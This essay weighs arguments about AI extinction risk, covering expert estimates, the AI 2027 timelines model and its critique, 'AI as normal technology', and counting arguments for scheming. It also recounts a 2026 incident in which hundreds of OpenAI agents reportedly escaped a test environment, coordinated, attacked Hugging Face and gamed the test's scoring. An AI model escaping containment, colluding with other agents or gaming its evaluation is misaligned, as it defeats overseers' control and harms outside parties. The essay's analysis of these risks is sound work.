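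Safety researchers at AI companies tend to give higher figures. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Irving's figure comes from interviews whose organisers used their own contacts and admit the sample is not representative. AI Impacts surveyed a broader group, but only one researcher in ten replied, and the survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less.

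Researchers can also be concerned about extinction without making it their main concern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

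Under Elizabeth Anderson's rule, a layperson should suspend judgment about the size of AI risk, because the specialists have not converged. Neither an estimate of 1% nor one of 30% contradicts a scientific consensus. Critics of high estimates therefore don't start with the low prior that Milgrom or Semmelweis faced, but they also can't put the whole burden of proof on the other side.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

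In April 2025 a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called AI 2027. By March 2027 in the scenario, an AI company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman coder speeds up AI research, superintelligence follows within the year, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone. The team offered 2027 as a plausible year rather than a median forecast, and published a model to support its dates.

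titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked that model two months later. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. But expertise in AI was hardly necessary, since the dispute was mostly about how to build a model, and titotal describes this one as fairly simple, with about 300 lines of code.

Part of the model extrapolates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every several months. The team gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to only

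T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. The table shows how long an AI would take to reach a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |

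An AI that can manage only 15-second tasks ought to be much further from replacing engineers than one that can manage 15-minute tasks. It is more than two years further away if the length of tasks AI can manage doubles at a steady rate, but only five months further if each doubling takes less time than the last. With shrinking doubling times, what AI could do in 2025 hardly affected the forecast date for replacing engineers.

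titotal argued that the team had no good justification for the curve and that it fitted past data poorly. The team's reason was that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. This is a fair reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't tell us to expect 10%. titotal also objected that the model's supposedly exponential version wasn't exponential, because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

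The team accepted that the model was imperfect but thought it was less bad than the others available. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly defends using flawed models to make decisions, though its author agrees with much of the critique and had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be true of some details, but a poor match is a serious problem for the accelerating curve because the early dates depend on that curve.

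Whether the flaw matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, it reaches one working year in January 2028 on the accelerating curve and in January 2030 on the steady one. Dropping the acceleration would badly weaken a forecast of 2027 or 2028, but not the claim that AI could automate programming within ten years. It would also have no bearing on whether such an AI would kill anyone, which the timelines model did not address.

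The team updated the model on 8 June, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought that most of the objections still stood. In December 2025 the team published a new model that moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later. In early 2026 it also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028.

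The team graded its own predictions, but it had no obvious motive to find that they were too fast. However, nine months is too early to tell from the grades whether the accelerating curve or the steady one is right, because a horizon on the accelerating curve would be only about 9% longer by then. By March 2027 it would be almost four times as long, though evaluators could measure the difference only if they still had long enough tasks.

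titotal offers no rival date, and mainly wants people to stop basing life decisions on weak models. In practice the alternative is to be much less certain, which means giving more probability to later dates and perhaps to some earlier ones too.

### Probabilities without a track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

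An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has never happened and no established theory predicts it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. They can prove that their judgment is good only on questions whose outcomes become known, which takes a very long time for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated catastrophes a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none of them happens, that result is only about 2.5 times as probable on the second forecaster's figures.

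People who take the danger seriously admit that it is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend line drawn from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would apply only to today's technology.

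Hickman (2024), who discloses working for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets us see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities usefully supplement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years. A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well has earned some trust about benchmarks, but that skill may not carry over to predicting extinction, just as Hoyle's skill with carbon did not carry over to influenza.

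Suppose a safety rule is justified if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. The rule is then worth having whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but if the risk could be either 0.1% or 5%, the unreliability of the estimates matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as making society more resilient. This is sensible, but a government that rejects the rule because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were below 1%, and it has no better evidence for that than its opponents have for 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some restrictions on AI could increase the risk, which is also a claim about the size of a risk.

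### AI as a normal technology

They set out their alternative in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, which they expect to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

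Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI an important job before it had performed well in less important ones. These are substantial predictions, and the 2024 essay provides no support for them. If nobody can reliably estimate the risk from AI, showing that it is low requires separate evidence.

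Members of the AI 2027 team answered that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies. Their more basic objection was that the developer of an AI good enough to automate AI research could use it at once, without waiting for ordinary firms to adopt it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives society time to find faults in the systems they use, but it may do little about a system that a developer runs on its own computers.

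In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that an AI able to do nearly everything a person can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about when, if ever, such an AI will arrive and how much control people will have over it.

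### Counting possible goals

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack an argument for high risk that concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In a long 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the AI had goals and was sophisticated enough to scheme.

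One reason he considered is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later, but relatively few goals are the ones its developers wanted. So training seems more likely to produce a schemer than an AI that means well.

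Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. The great majority of functions that match a network's training data give nonsense on new data, yet trained networks usually do well on it because training strongly favours some functions over others. They also object to treating every possible goal as equally likely, since the result depends on how one counts. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 50 centimetres, but if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do.

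Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as turntrout, also rejects the prominent counting arguments for deceptive AI, and worries that people are asking for laws based on unsound reasoning. Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network rather than the functions it could compute. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. This correctly predicts that networks will usually do well on new data, but leaves open how many of the simple results are schemers. Others pointed out that networks often failed on new data until engineers found ways to prevent it, and nobody has yet had to find out whether engineers can also prevent scheming.

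An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues partly supports both sides. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end, so it had learned the wrong goal. But putting the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed this. The AI was not scheming, and it was far simpler than the systems that worry Carlsmith. Still, the experiment shows that what an AI learns depends on the details of training, so finding out what it will learn takes experiments rather than counting.

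Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals is a weak argument for scheming. If that argument had doubled the odds in Carlsmith's estimate, removing it would lower his 25% to about 14%, because the odds would fall from 1:3 to 1:6. That reduction matters, but 14% is still far from zero. As in the three-way calculation for scientific theories, the probability that one explanation loses doesn't all go to the one the critic favours. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without scheming, for example by openly pursuing a badly chosen goal or by helping a person who wants to cause one.

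In an earlier essay, "AI is easy to control" (2023), Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that training adjusts the whole network directly. Parents and employers have much cruder tools and still influence people fairly well. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from the text they train on.

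Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, replied that this argument assumed future AI would be much like the language models of 2023. A developer who can read every number in a model may also still not understand what the numbers do. Developers can use training to remove bad behaviour only after they find it in tests.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's AI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and according to SMARTmania they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get round it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to Insider.gr's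 *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The attack is evidence against the claim that AI is easy to control. Being able to read and change every number in the network did not help OpenAI while nobody was watching what the agents did. But the agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, which training rewards. These findings show no sign that they had been hiding a long-term plan to gain power. The attack therefore does little to support the argument that Belrose and Pope criticised, though hundreds of agents breaking rules together could be very dangerous without such a plan.

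Some invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% if it is hard and 1% if it is easy, for a total risk of 5.5%. If incidents like these are four times as likely when AI is hard to control, seeing them raises the 50% to 80%, but raises the total risk only to 8.2%. Strong evidence against "AI is easy to control" can leave the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe mostly open, because a system that breaks into a company's computers may still be far from able to kill everyone.

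The attack also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. They have argued for monitoring and limits on access, and both failed in this case. Outside investigators established what had happened within weeks, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic said in September that they were open to slowing down. Society learns to handle other dangerous technologies in roughly this way. But a company with excellent reasons to keep its agents in a test environment failed to do so, and their essay relied on people being fairly good at such containment.

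Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had criticised Yudkowsky for overconfidence, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His view deserves some attention because he had pushed back against exaggerated claims before. But a "meaningful risk" could be 2% or 30%, so his statement is little help in deciding whose estimates are right.

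AI capabilities have improved quickly. NDTV Profit describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that rated the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols out of ten. Protocols for work with bacteria and viruses passed the institute's threshold of five in 2025, and those for bacteria came close to nine in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses.

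Results like these should make anyone who expected AI to stall less confident. Narayanan and Kapoor need to change their view less, since they expected rapid progress in methods and slow adoption. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, similarly argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a design for a virus isn't enough to produce one, because a mistake in the order, temperature or surroundings can ruin the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team answers that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The difficulty Xing describes makes any one attempt less likely to succeed, but it matters less if an AI can try many times, and it applies only to catastrophes that need a new germ.

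Adoption has been slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The Los Angeles Times reports that some companies started using agents this year for jobs such as market research and negotiating with suppliers, and that the agents still make mistakes. According to Portfolio, LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That would be at least five times the share in the 2024 study, but more than four-fifths of working hours would still be done without it. AI could spread faster than the experts expect, but nothing here suggests that it will soon take over the economy.

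But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in their developer's own test, so slow adoption by other companies did not protect against them. The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast AI spreads through the economy, but counts somewhat against them on how well people control it. A reader who combined these into a single verdict on "AI as a normal technology" would miss the more useful part of the evidence from 2026.

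### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News that claims about extinction can't be proved or disproved. She is nearly right about the headline figures. Suppose Hubinger puts the risk at 10% for the next decade and a critic puts it at 1%. Survival is only 1.1 times as probable on the critic's estimate as on Hubinger's, so if everyone is still alive in ten years, that will hardly change our opinion of either of them. If everyone is dead, no one will be left to compare the estimates. The same problem applies equally to Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1%.

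Several parts of the dispute can be checked against events. We will know by the end of 2027 whether AI 2027's dates were right, and by 2030 whether AI assists with close to 18% of working hours. LEAP's experts give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The outcome will help show whether governments respond to warnings as some of the optimists expect.

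Other claims can't be settled yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will take decades could look right for ten years and then turn out to be wrong. Researchers can study whether existing systems scheme, but Carlsmith was writing about systems far more capable than people, which don't exist yet, and the methods that control today's AI may or may not work on them. Until then, a run of harmless years or a run of incidents with today's agents would be only weak evidence about whether those more capable systems will kill everyone.
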